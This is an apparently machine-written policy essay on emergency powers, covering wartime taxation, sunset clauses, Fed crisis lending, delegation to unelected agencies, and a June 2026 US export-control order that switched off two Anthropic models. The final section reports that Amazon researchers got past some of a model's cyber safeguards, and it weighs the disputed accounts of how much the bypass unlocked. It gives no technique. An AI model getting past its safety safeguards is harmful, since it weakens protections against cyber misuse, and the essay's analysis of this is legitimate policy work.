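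The Second World War supports the ratchet argument better on taxation than on spending. Federal spending rose from about 10 percent of national output in 1940 to more than 40 percent in 1944, but fell to about 11 percent by 1948, so little of the increase remained before the Korean War. Taxation changed much more, with the number of Americans owing federal income tax rising from about 4 million in 1939 to more than 40 million in 1945.

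To collect the wartime income tax, the US government required employers to withhold it from wages, a practice that continues today. Milton Friedman, who worked on withholding at the Treasury, later said it had been necessary in wartime but that he wished there were some way to abolish it.

It is hard to prove that a crisis caused lasting growth in government, because government might have grown anyway. Suppose government spending is 10 percent of output before a war, 40 percent at its peak and 14 percent ten years later. If it would have reached 13 percent without the war, the ratchet accounts for only one of the four percentage points of growth. Higgs himself emphasized the range of things government does, which is even harder to measure than spending.

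About nine in ten constitutions contain emergency provisions. The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt (2022) compared these provisions with deaths in natural disasters, adjusting for the severity of the disasters. More people died where the constitution gave the executive greater advantages in an emergency. The economists had not expected this, and they think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. Countries with stronger executives may also differ in other ways that make disasters deadlier, so the result gives more reason to doubt that emergency powers save lives than to conclude that they increase deaths.

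The political scientists Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney studied 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that democracy was 75 percent more likely to erode during a state of emergency. Emergencies may not have caused all of the difference, because leaders who already want to weaken democracy have a reason to declare them, and a war or coup attempt can lead to both a state of emergency and democratic erosion.

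### Which powers ended

The table covers several agencies and powers from earlier sections, along with others that lasted longer. Because these are selected examples, the table cannot show what share of emergency powers persist.

| Power or agency | Start | Intended end | Actual end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank emergency | March 1933 | None fixed | 1978, under the 1976 act |
| Office of Scientific Research and Development | June 1941 | With the war | December 1947 |
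| War Production Board | January 1942 | With the war | November 1945 |
| The Fed's power to buy bonds directly from the Treasury | March 1942 | December 1944 | 1981 |
| Withholding of income tax from wages | January 1943 | None, though the first tax collected this way was due to end with the war | Still in force |
| Defense Production Act | September 1950 | A fixed date, which Congress has moved at least 53 times | Still in force |
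| Iran emergency | November 1979 | One year, unless renewed | Still in force in 2026 |
| The Fed's 2008 lending programmes | March to November 2008 | Dates the Fed set and later extended | February to June 2010 |
| The Fed's 2020 lending programmes | March to April 2020 | September 2020 for most | December 2020 to July 2021 |
| Covid national emergency | March 2020 | One year, unless renewed | April 2023 |
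| Covid liability shield | March 2020 | October 2024 | Extended to December 2029 |
| Britain's Coronavirus Act | March 2020 | March 2022 | March 2022 for most temporary powers |

The agencies and lending programmes in the table closed within a few years, while several legal powers lasted for decades. One likely reason is that agencies and programmes need money and staff every day, whereas an unused power costs almost nothing to keep. For example, the Second War Powers Act let the Fed buy bonds directly from the Treasury, and Congress kept renewing that power for 36 years after the war because it was occasionally useful for managing the government's cash.

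Closing an agency does not necessarily end its work. The War Production Board's remaining controls passed to a new Civilian Production Administration, and the armed forces and the Public Health Service took over some of the science agency's research contracts. If the table listed only the closures, it would overstate how much government shrank.

The Brennan Center for Justice's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) lists November 2025 as the most recent renewal of the Iran emergency. The conflict with Iran is a real reason to keep sanctions, but keeping them for 46 years did not require an emergency law. Congress could have made them permanent and set their limits through ordinary legislation.

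### Designs that end on time

A sunset clause ends a power on a fixed date unless somebody renews it. How well this works depends on who can renew the power and how difficult that is. Under the National Emergencies Act, 55 of 100 senators could not end an emergency that the president wants to keep, because overriding his veto takes 67 votes. They could end it if the emergency needed a Senate majority to continue. Such a rule would have ended the border emergency in 2019. A similar Senate bill that year would have made emergencies expire after 30 days unless both houses approved them.

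South Africa's constitution makes a state of emergency harder to prolong than to declare. An emergency lapses after 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, for at most three months at a time. The first extension needs a majority and later ones need 60 percent. In a chamber of 100, 41 members could end a long emergency by refusing to extend it, while under the American rule 34 senators can keep one in force. The higher threshold also means that a minority might end an emergency while the danger remains.

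Legislators can also renew powers out of habit. The Patriot Act, which widened surveillance after the attacks of September 2001, set sunset dates for 16 provisions. Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006 and did not let the other two lapse until 2020. Still, the Defense Production Act's sunset ended the powers over prices, wages and property in 1953, and each renewal since has given Congress a chance to change the rest.

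Temporary staff make an agency easier to close. Many of the wartime science agency's researchers had university posts to return to, and its contracts often ran for only six months. Vannevar Bush himself wanted the agency to end with the war. Winding it up took more than two years, but its leaders did not fight to preserve it, whereas Higgs would have expected career officials to do so. However, temporary staff take their expertise with them when they leave, as HHS found after the Defense Department withdrew from the vaccine programme.

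High interest rates can have a similar effect on emergency lending. Borrowing from the Fed was expensive once markets recovered, so few firms still needed most of the 2008 programmes when they closed, and the Fed faced little pressure to keep them open.

Funding an emergency programme from a separate budget gives someone outside the agency running it a say in when it ends. In November 2020 the Treasury secretary, Steven Mnuchin, refused to extend the Fed programmes backed by CARES Act money past the end of the year and asked the Fed to return the unused money. The Fed said publicly that it preferred to keep the programmes. It had a reasonable case, since Covid deaths were rising, but markets did not relapse after the programmes closed.

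### When a power expires too soon

The strongest objection to sunset clauses is that a power may lapse just when the government needs it. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) records two lapses in the past 40 years, from October 1990 to August 1991 and in October and November 2025. The first began two months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, and the United States fought the entire Gulf War without the act. The Defense Department relied on other laws to give its orders priority.

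The second lapse lasted about six weeks, until the president signed a stopgap funding law on 12 November (Congressional Research Service, *Overview of Continuing Appropriations for FY2026 (Division A of P.L. 119-37)*, 2025). During the lapse, agencies could not issue new contracts with priority ratings or add ratings to existing ones. The law firm Haynes Boone thought they could arguably still place rated orders under contracts that already had a rating. The clause that preserved existing contracts therefore reduced the damage, but it could not have helped an agency dealing with a new supplier.

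Together the lapses lasted about eleven and a half months out of 480, or roughly 2.4 percent of the time. If emergencies came at random, about one in 40 would begin during a lapse. An emergency might lead Congress to renew the act quickly, although the Gulf War did not.

The danger is greater when Congress renews a law for only a few months at a time. After the Defense Production Act lapsed in 2025, Congress set it to expire on 30 January 2026, then moved the date to 30 September (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026). A stopgap law that Trump signed in early September moved the date again, to 11 December (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026). Congress has previously renewed the act through the annual defence bill, but that bill's future is uncertain after the November elections, according to The Legal 500's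 *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

A law that protects companies when they share information about cyber attacks has the same December deadline. Banks and utilities want Congress to extend it to 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*).

The R Street Institute's *President Biden’s Defense Production Act power grab* argues that presidents don't need a broad standing power because Congress has passed special laws when emergencies required them. The history partly supports this. Congress passed the First War Powers Act in eleven days and the bank rescue in thirteen, and it could have authorized the pandemic uses of the Defense Production Act in its Covid relief laws. But a bank facing a run could fail in less than thirteen days. A new law is a better substitute for standing authority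 when an emergency develops over weeks and legislators agree on what to do.

An executive branch that loses one power may also turn to a broader one. After the main export-control law lapsed, presidents kept its restrictions in place for most of the period from 1994 to 2018 by declaring national emergencies under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Companies could rely on the rules continuing, but Congress lost much of the control that the law's expiration date was supposed to give it.

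Congress could reduce the risk of a lapse without making emergency powers permanent. It could renew them for five years at a time, on dates well away from budget deadlines and elections. It could also let a power continue for 60 days if the sunset date fell during a declared emergency, and then require a vote. Congress should allow only one extension, because a president who could get more would have a reason to keep declaring emergencies.

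## Whether fast action by unelected agencies is legitimate

Sunset clauses limit how long officials can use an emergency power, but they do not settle who should have it. On 16 September 2008 the Fed's governors agreed to lend AIG up to $85 billion. None of them was elected, and the president could not dismiss them merely for disagreeing with him. Thirteen days later the House of Representatives voted down a wider bank rescue, so if the loan had needed the House's approval, AIG might have gone bankrupt before getting it.

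### Arguments for and against delegation

Legislatures delegate such decisions to agencies partly because agencies have more expertise. Few members of Congress can value an insurer's subsidiaries or check the statistics of a vaccine trial. But an economist who can estimate how likely AIG is to repay has no special knowledge of whether taxpayers or AIG's creditors should bear the loss if it doesn't.

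The usual argument for independent central banks, known as credible commitment, is that lenders are more likely to believe a promise of low inflation from officials who never face an election. An elected government can cut interest rates before a vote to raise employment, and most of the resulting inflation will come afterward. Lenders know this, and if they expect 5 percent inflation instead of 2, they will want about three percentage points more interest, which costs a government borrowing $100 billion about $3 billion a year. Politicians may also gain from giving up control. In Mercatus Center's *Paul Tucker on Central Bank Independence and Unelected Power*, Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, suggests that a left-wing government made the Bank independent because mishandling monetary policy would have helped its right-wing rivals back into power.

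The third argument for independence is speed, since a handful of governors can vote in an afternoon. But an agency can act quickly without being independent. The Treasury guaranteed money-market funds three days after the run on them began, even though the president could have dismissed the Treasury secretary at any time. To act that quickly, the Treasury needed standing authority and money. The commitment argument also fits emergencies poorly, because the hardest promise to keep in a crisis is often not to rescue reckless firms.

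The argument against delegation is that officials whom voters can remove should make the choices that move wealth or risk between citizens. If the Fed's $85 billion loan to AIG had a 5 percent chance of default, and the Fed would have lost 40 percent of the money in a default, the expected loss would have been $1.7 billion. The public would have borne that loss because the Fed passes its profits to the Treasury, but Fed governors serve terms of up to 14 years and voters could not remove them.

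Taken literally, this principle would rule out central banking. Raising interest rates by one point benefits savers but costs a household with a $200,000 variable-rate mortgage about $2,000 a year. A workable version has to distinguish between decisions that affect some people more than others and decisions about whom to help. Elected politicians also sometimes prefer to leave unpopular choices to somebody else, and Tucker observes in *How the European Central Bank and Other Independent Agencies Reveal a Gap* that central banks can now substitute for governments tempted to do this.

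### Consent and results

The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two reasons people might accept a government's decisions. Input legitimacy comes from consent and procedure, for example when elected representatives vote on a measure after an open debate. Output legitimacy comes from results, when a measure solves the problem it was meant to solve.

A decision can have a good outcome without legislative approval, or approval without a good outcome. AIG repaid its loan and the Fed made a profit, but Congress had not voted on the rescue. In 1976 Congress voted openly for the swine flu programme, which vaccinated 40 million people, but the expected pandemic did not occur.

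Good results alone are a weak justification for emergency powers, because officials must decide before they know the results, and a reckless loan may be repaid through luck. Tucker (2023), in *Unelected Power*, argues that legitimacy makes a system of government resilient when policies fail, as some inevitably will. If people accept an agency only for its successes, they have no reason to accept it after a failure. Consent given long in advance also has a weakness, since few members of Congress who voted for section 13(3) in 1932 can have expected the Fed to take over most of an insurance company.

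### Tucker's principles applied to two Fed rescues

Tucker has one set of tests for whether to delegate a task to an independent agency and another for how to delegate it. Money and Banking's *Making unelected power legitimate* notes that the tests can apply well beyond finance. The first five rows of the table concern whether to delegate. The other five follow the headings in OMFIF's *Delegating power to the governors* (2018), which are purpose, procedures, principles, transparency and accountability, and emergency powers.

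| Tucker's test | AIG loan, 2008 | Corporate bond purchases, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| The agency has a clear goal | Weak: the law described the emergency but not the purpose of a rescue | Better: since 2010, the law has required lending to support the financial system |
| The public's preferences are settled | No: the House rejected a wider rescue 13 days later | Mostly: the Senate passed the CARES Act 96 to 0 |
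| Politicians would find it hard to keep the promise themselves | No: this was one rescue, not a lasting policy | Partly: investors had to believe the promise for months |
| Experts expect the method to work | Doubtful: officials rewrote the terms within two months | Fairly: the European Central Bank had bought corporate bonds since 2016 |
| The agency avoids big choices about who gains | No: AIG's creditors were protected and its shareholders lost most of the company | Partly: the Fed bought widely, but only large firms sell bonds |
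| The law sets the agency's purpose and limits | Partly: it allowed loans but did not mention taking shares | Mostly: Congress had excluded failing firms and provided money for losses |
| The law says who decides, and how | Yes: at least five governors | Yes: at least five governors and the Treasury secretary |
| The agency publishes principles for using its discretion | No: it had let Lehman fail the day before | Mostly: it published which bonds qualified |
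| Legislators can follow and question its decisions | Late: the public learned which banks AIG had paid six months later | Yes: the Fed listed its purchases every month |
| The rules say what happens at the edge of its powers in an emergency | No | Mostly: the Treasury secretary had to approve, and only Congress could go further |

The last test is Tucker's rule for emergencies, that legislators should decide beforehand what an agency must do when it reaches the limit of its powers but could still do more to contain a crisis. Usually it should go to elected politicians, who can extend its powers or refuse. On the evening of the AIG loan in 2008, Paulson and Bernanke met congressional leaders to inform them rather than ask for permission.

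Tucker also thinks a central bank should not lend to a firm it believes is fundamentally insolvent, because that moves losses from the firm's creditors to the public. The AIG loan arguably met this condition, since AIG had valuable subsidiaries to pledge. When central banks buy company debt, Tucker wants them to buy as wide a range as possible and choose by formula, so that officials do not pick which firms get credit. The Fed did roughly this from June 2020, when it began buying bonds in line with a broad index.

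On these tests, the 2020 purchases were considerably more legitimate than the AIG loan, mainly because Congress rewrote section 13(3) between the two and voted money for the purchases four days after the Fed announced them. The tests do not show what officials should have done in 2008, when no elected official had the power to lend to AIG and the company would probably have gone bankrupt before Congress acted. They are more useful to legislators, who could have given the Treasury such a power years earlier.

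### Lawsuits over the AIG loan and European bond purchases

Courts also check agencies, but slowly. The suit by AIG's former chief executive sought about $40 billion for shareholders. The trial judge thought the Fed had exceeded its powers but awarded nothing, because without the loan AIG would have gone bankrupt and shareholders would probably have lost everything. The appeals court held that any claim belonged to AIG itself, whose board had decided in 2013 not to sue. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2018, nine and a half years after the loan.

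European courts settled more of the question, although they also took years. In 2012 the European Central Bank (ECB) promised to buy the bonds of struggling governments on certain conditions. It never had to buy any, because the promise calmed investors. German politicians and academics sued, claiming the bank was making economic policy, which the EU's treaties leave to elected governments. The European Court of Justice ruled in 2015 that the plan was lawful monetary policy, and the German Constitutional Court accepted this in 2016.

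A second dispute concerned an ECB programme of government bond purchases that began in 2015 and eventually exceeded €2 trillion. The European Court of Justice upheld it in December 2018. On 5 May 2020 the German Constitutional Court refused to follow that ruling. It held that the ECB had not shown that it had weighed the programme's benefits against its effects on savers, house prices and government budgets. Unless the ECB showed this within three months, Germany's central bank would have to stop taking part.

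The ECB supplied documents explaining its reasoning, the German parliament and government accepted them, and the purchases continued. In 2021 the Constitutional Court rejected requests to enforce its judgment further. The European Commission opened a case against Germany for defying the European court, then dropped it in December 2021 after Germany affirmed that EU law takes precedence.

The German judgment got elected representatives an explanation of who gained and lost from the purchases, but five years too late for them to use it, and no purchases were reversed. The judgment expressly excluded the ECB's pandemic purchases, so it did not interrupt an emergency programme. In Tucker's view, judges who guard against arbitrary decisions cannot cure a democratic deficit. The German case supports him, since the court could demand reasons but parliament had to judge whether they were good enough.

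### The Supreme Court on agency heads

The US Supreme Court's two rulings of 29 June 2026 concern who can dismiss the decision-makers. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the majority reasoned that the president must be able to remove officials who exercise his power, because only removable officials are "accountable to the President, and the President to the people" (quoted in Texas Standard).

This is the simplest democratic case against independent agencies, but voters' control over the president is weaker than it sounds. They choose a president on many issues at once, and they can't vote out one who is in his second term. The agencies' independence also had democratic consent, because elected legislators had voted for it. But most of those legislators had left office long before, and voters in 2026 had even less influence over a commissioner than over the president.

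In the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026), five of the nine justices made an exception for the Fed. President Trump had tried to dismiss Lisa Cook in August 2025 over an allegation, which she denies, that she committed mortgage fraud before joining the board. The majority's reasoning had several steps:

- Courts may review whether the president has "cause" to dismiss a governor.
- The threshold for cause is substantial, and depends on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's duties.
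- A governor is entitled to notice of the charges and a chance to respond, which a social media post demanding her resignation did not provide.
- A court may keep her in office while the case continues.
- The protection is constitutional, because Congress had also kept the early national banks of 1791 and 1816 independent of the president.

The ruling upheld the governors' protection from removal without deciding whether the allegation against Cook was true or, if true, sufficient grounds to remove her. A footnote lets the president try again if he follows a proper procedure. In October 2026 he set up a committee of three members of his administration, which scheduled a closed hearing for 14 December, according to National Law Review's *Trump Committee to Hold Hearing on Possible Removal of Lisa D. Cook*. In November, Cook's lawyers said she would not take part and called the committee a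 façade for a decision already made (Los Angeles Times' *Federal Reserve’s Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026)).

For now, a president must give reasons for removing a Fed governor, which a court might reject, and the governor can keep voting in the meantime. Good Authority's *SCOTUS stays Cook slaughter* considers this only partial protection, because the Fed remains exposed to presidential threats. The majority worried that a governor who could be dismissed over any past misstep would vote with that in mind.

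The historical basis for the exception is also disputed. Justice Thomas pointed out in dissent that the early national banks did not set monetary policy or act as lenders of last resort. Justice Barrett asked whether all of the Fed's existing regulatory powers are connected closely enough to monetary policy to qualify. The majority upheld the Fed with its existing enforcement powers, so its emergency lending is probably safe. But it warned that Congress might not be able to give the Fed new regulatory powers only distantly related to monetary policy.

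This makes it harder to create an independent agency for a new kind of emergency. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) suggests that courts may look for a precedent from the founding era before allowing other exceptions. DLA Piper (2026) reports that the dissenters in *Slaughter* listed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission among the agencies that would lose their protection.

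An agency can act independently without legal protection. The FDA's commissioner has never had such protection, yet in October 2020 the agency published its two-month rule for vaccines after the White House had objected. Public attention and the vaccine companies' need for a trusted regulator probably helped, but a less visible agency could not count on either.

### Checks and what they cost in time

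Legislators can make an unelected agency more accountable without taking the decision away from it. Most of these checks cause little or no delay.

| Check | Example | Delay before the agency can act |
|---|---|---|
| Approval by a member of the elected government | The Treasury secretary approved the Fed's commercial paper programme on the day it was announced, 17 March 2020 | Hours |
| Report to the legislature | The Fed must report to Congress within seven days of authorizing emergency lending | None |
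| Deadline for disclosure | The Fed must name borrowers within a year of a programme's closing | None |
| Audit | Congress ordered an audit of the Fed's crisis lending in July 2010, and GAO published it a year later | None |
| Later ratification | Britain's emergency regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them | None |

Suppose an insurer will run out of cash in 36 hours. If the Treasury secretary takes four hours to approve a loan, the central bank still has 32 hours to arrange it. If Congress had to vote first and took 13 days, as it did over the 2008 bank rescue, the money would arrive 11.5 days too late.

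The checks have other drawbacks. Requiring approval gives the president's appointee a veto, which he could use to protect allies or punish opponents, and it makes the agency less independent when independence matters most. Disclosure can bring back the stigma of borrowing, so a delay before publication is reasonable. Audits take staff time and come late. GAO's audit recommended clearer rules on conflicts of interest and on awarding contracts without competition, but it came nearly three years after the AIG loan.

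Later ratification comes closest to restoring consent, but legislators may feel they have no real choice, because rejecting a loan the agency has already made may cause the panic the loan was meant to prevent.

### Decisions that nobody can reverse

Of these checks, only approval can stop a decision before it takes effect. This mattered in the case of AIG, which had sold banks a form of insurance against losses on mortgage investments. In November 2008 the New York Fed arranged for the banks to receive full value, about $62 billion including collateral they already held, to cancel the contracts. A year later, the inspector general for the government's rescue programme criticized officials for making little effort to get the banks to accept less. By then the banks had the money, and no audit or hearing recovered any of it.

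Defenders of later review can reply that officials behave differently if they expect to explain themselves, which is plausible for those who will still be in office or who care about their reputations. But a reviewer who knows the outcome may blame an official for a reasonable gamble that failed, and officials who fear this may do too little. A short note written at the time, listing the options and the reasons for the choice, would make the review fairer and might take only an hour. The Fed left no such record of its decision on Lehman, and people were still arguing about its reasons a decade later.

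Even when review can't undo what an agency has already done, it can also stop the rest of a programme or prohibit a repeat, as Congress did with the Treasury's money-market guarantee. Courts can sometimes award compensation, although the AIG shareholders' suit shows how hard that is to win. Review can also change the rules for the next crisis, as it did in 2010, which helps future taxpayers but not those who paid for the mistake.

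These replies are convincing for programmes that run for months and are open to many borrowers, but much weaker for a single payment to named firms. An elected official should approve such a payment beforehand, because nobody can reverse the decision and a delay of hours matters little by comparison.

If even the elected official lacks authority, the agency could lend a firm just enough to stay open for two weeks while legislators decide whether to help. But the firm's best-informed lenders would withdraw their money in that time, and if legislators refused to help, the remaining creditors and the public would bear larger losses.

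## The June 2026 export-control order on two AI models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent a private letter to Anthropic, an American AI company, requiring a licence before any foreign person could use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off worldwide the same day. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, signed the letter. The president can dismiss him at any time, so an elected leader had more control over this decision than over the Fed's loan to AIG. However, Lutnick published no reasons for the order.

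### The voluntary review of 2 June

Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, on AI and cybersecurity. According to the newsletter writer thezvi, in *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*, Trump had cancelled an earlier signing because he thought the order might be too burdensome, then signed it with one change.

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary review of frontier models. A developer could let the government examine a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could work with officials to choose those partners. The director of the National Security Agency would use classified tests of models' cyber capabilities to decide which ones the review covered.

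The section on this review includes a disclaimer that it does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The disclaimer applies only to that section, and the order elsewhere preserves agencies' existing powers, so Commerce could still use a different law.

Anthropic released its models before the review existed. Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic* reports that in April the company had given an early version, Mythos Preview, to only about 50 partners because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 9 June it released Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that defend computers and run infrastructure. It released Fable 5, a similar model with extra safeguards, to the public. Several sources told Fox Business, in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls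 on latest AI models*, that officials had made clear to Anthropic that this release would be the first test of the new order.

### From the warning to the withdrawal

| Date in 2026 | Event | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview to about 50 partners | Warning about what such models can do |
| 9 to 12 June | Amazon researchers get past some of Fable 5's safeguards | Warning about the safeguards |
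| 12 June | Commerce sends the letter | Decision |
| 12 June | Anthropic disables both models | First operation and full effect |
| 26 June | Commerce exempts some users of Mythos 5 | Partial reversal |
| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the licence requirement | Reversal |

The government got the models switched off within three days of the discovery of the bypass, or in about two months if counted from April. Either is very fast, partly because stopping a product takes much less work than making one. Commerce did not need to build a factory or run a trial, and Anthropic did the only technical work. It had a strong reason to comply, because the letter threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

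The shutdown went further than the letter required, since the letter did not bar American users. If officials wanted safer models rather than no models, they did not fully get what they wanted until 30 June, when they were satisfied with Anthropic's commitments.

Those commitments came out of negotiations in which Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, met Lutnick and other senior officials (Fortune, 2026). On 26 June Lutnick let a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a licence, but the exemption did not cover Fable 5. Four days later he lifted the controls on both models. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Fable 5 returned on 1 July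 with additional safeguards.

### The two legal grounds

Commerce normally uses is-informed letters to stop sales of chips or chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, and it often follows them with public restrictions. The power was familiar, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this use unprecedented. The law firm Mayer Brown, in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), identifies two grounds in the letter:

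- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

To use these powers, Commerce had to treat an AI model as controlled technology. The law defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, but Commerce did not name any such item in the letter. A January 2025 rule had covered model weights, the numbers a model learns during training, but not the model itself. The Trump administration abandoned that rule within months.

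Commerce also had to treat remote access as an export. When a programmer in Toronto asks Fable 5 a question, the weights stay on the provider's computers and the programmer receives only the answer. Commerce had advised in three opinions, issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Mayer Brown also points to a bill that would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that Commerce lacks it now. The bill is weak evidence of what the older law means because Congress has not passed it, but the opinions are stronger evidence because companies had relied on them for years.

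To cover foreigners inside the United States, the letter relied on the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing technology to them as exporting it to their own countries. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that a user who sees only a model's answers has received its technology. Commerce could reply that a rival can send a model huge numbers of questions and train a new model on the answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic itself has accused foreign AI companies of doing this. The essay responds that the deemed-export rule excludes compiled software, even though an expert can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. The comparison is helpful but imperfect, since distillation may be easier than reconstructing source code.

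The second ground fits the order worst. Mayer Brown accepts that there was public evidence of a military-intelligence risk, but the rule concerns particular countries, while Commerce applied it to every foreign person, including Canadians and Britons.

No court settled any of this. Legion, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June because its developers in Canada had lost access to Fable 5. Anthropic was not a party to the suit. NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access* quotes Legion's claim that the harm was "immediate, irreparable, and existential". Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* reports that Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, worried that the government could do the same to another company, such as OpenAI. Legion dropped the suit after Commerce withdrew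 the order, as Sawicki (2026) reported in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*.

### How dangerous was the bypass?

The government was seriously concerned that a public model could be made to reliably provide the abilities of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release. Officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a reliable way to do this. They also said Anthropic had dismissed their concerns. A source close to the company denied this and said that officials gave no details in their first call and only asked for Fable 5 to be taken down within 90 minutes.

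Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a much smaller problem. The company said the bypass was narrow and that the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass. The US and British governments and other testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's safeguards before the release without finding a method that opened a wide range of cyber abilities. Anthropic argued that if every developer had to recall models over such findings, almost all new releases would stop.

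These accounts conflict on the most important fact, how much ability the bypass unlocked, and both come from interested parties. Anthropic had filed for a stock market listing on 1 June, and the unnamed officials were defending their own decision. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* reports that the cybersecurity executive Katie Moussouris thought the bypass produced information far more useful to defenders than to attackers. Her view supports Anthropic's account of the demonstration, but does not rule out that officials knew of something worse.

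In testimony to a House committee in July (S&P Global, 2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, said the order rested on the government's "evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". He would not say whether Amazon's chief executive had first raised the matter with the White House, as the *Wall Street Journal* had reported. The government has not published the evaluation, so outsiders cannot judge whether the danger justified acting within hours.

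### The earlier dispute with the Pentagon

Some critics suspected a political motive behind the order because Anthropic was already fighting the government in court. The company had asked for two exceptions in its Defense Department contract, for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company an ultimatum and threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which can force a company to accept government orders, as Grantham-Philips (2026) reported in *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*.

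On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that the company was a supply-chain risk to national security. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier threat to compel Anthropic to supply its product. The government presumably made that threat because it wanted the product, but a supply-chain designation treats the product as too risky to use.

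The Defense Department made designations under two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts on 9 March.

| | Section 3252 of title 10 | Section 4713 of title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Outcome | Blocked on 26 March; struck down on 27 August | Upheld on 25 September by a divided panel |
| Result | Hegseth cannot stop other defence contractors from doing business with Anthropic | The department can remove Anthropic's products from its own systems |

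The California judge found that the Defense Department had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process, and the law on how agencies make decisions. At a July hearing, the judge had seemed unconvinced that the designation answered a real threat rather than punishing the company for its public criticism, according to Law360's *Judge Wary Of DOD Excuse For Anthropic Security Risk Label*. In October, Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider its ruling, arguing that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

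The August ruling makes it more reasonable to suspect the June order, but it concerned a different department and a different law. OpenAI also limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners on 26 June at the government's request, which is evidence of a wider security policy. However, the government made that request before GPT-5.6 launched, whereas it issued Anthropic a legal order three days after Anthropic's launch. Officials may have treated Anthropic more harshly because of the bypass, the earlier dispute, or both.

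### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the voluntary review framework in August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unreleased on 13 October, when Conner (2026) called it a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* and asked which models it covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. On 3 December the White House set dates for audits and internal controls under a separate voluntary accord with six companies.

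The word "licensing" is fairly accurate in practice, though legally wrong, since a developer can still release a model without permission. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know Commerce has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the executive order's process. A developer who skips the voluntary review therefore risks a letter like the one Anthropic received. Four days before that letter, Heath (2026) objected in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* that the executive order relied on broad discretion and bypassed ordinary rulemaking.

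The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises the opposite worry, that a voluntary review may miss dangerous models if developers decline to take part or if 30 days is too short. The threat of a letter makes developers less likely to decline, but it doesn't give reviewers more time.

Secrecy is partly justified, because published tests could help attackers or let developers train models to pass. But *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) notes that the government has long published export-control thresholds, such as the length of encryption keys, while keeping its testing methods classified. De Mooy wants officials to say what kinds of capability bring a model under review, and to let the developer release it when the review period ends unless they invoke a specific law. De Mooy also wants developers to get written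 reasons and a right of appeal. By August, about 100 organisations had received early access to restricted models, and nobody outside the process knew how officials had chosen those organisations.

### What the speed cost

Commerce never published the order in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The public first saw it when Bloomberg printed the letter on 16 June. Two days later, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). The members asked for the evidence, whether other models had the same capability, what would get the order lifted, and whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that section 4817 requires. Kessler later said that other departments had not reviewed the order and that is-informed letters do not need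 interagency review. Skipping that review saved time on 12 June, but it does not explain why Commerce gave no public reasons during the next 18 days. A one-page summary without technical details would have told attackers little.

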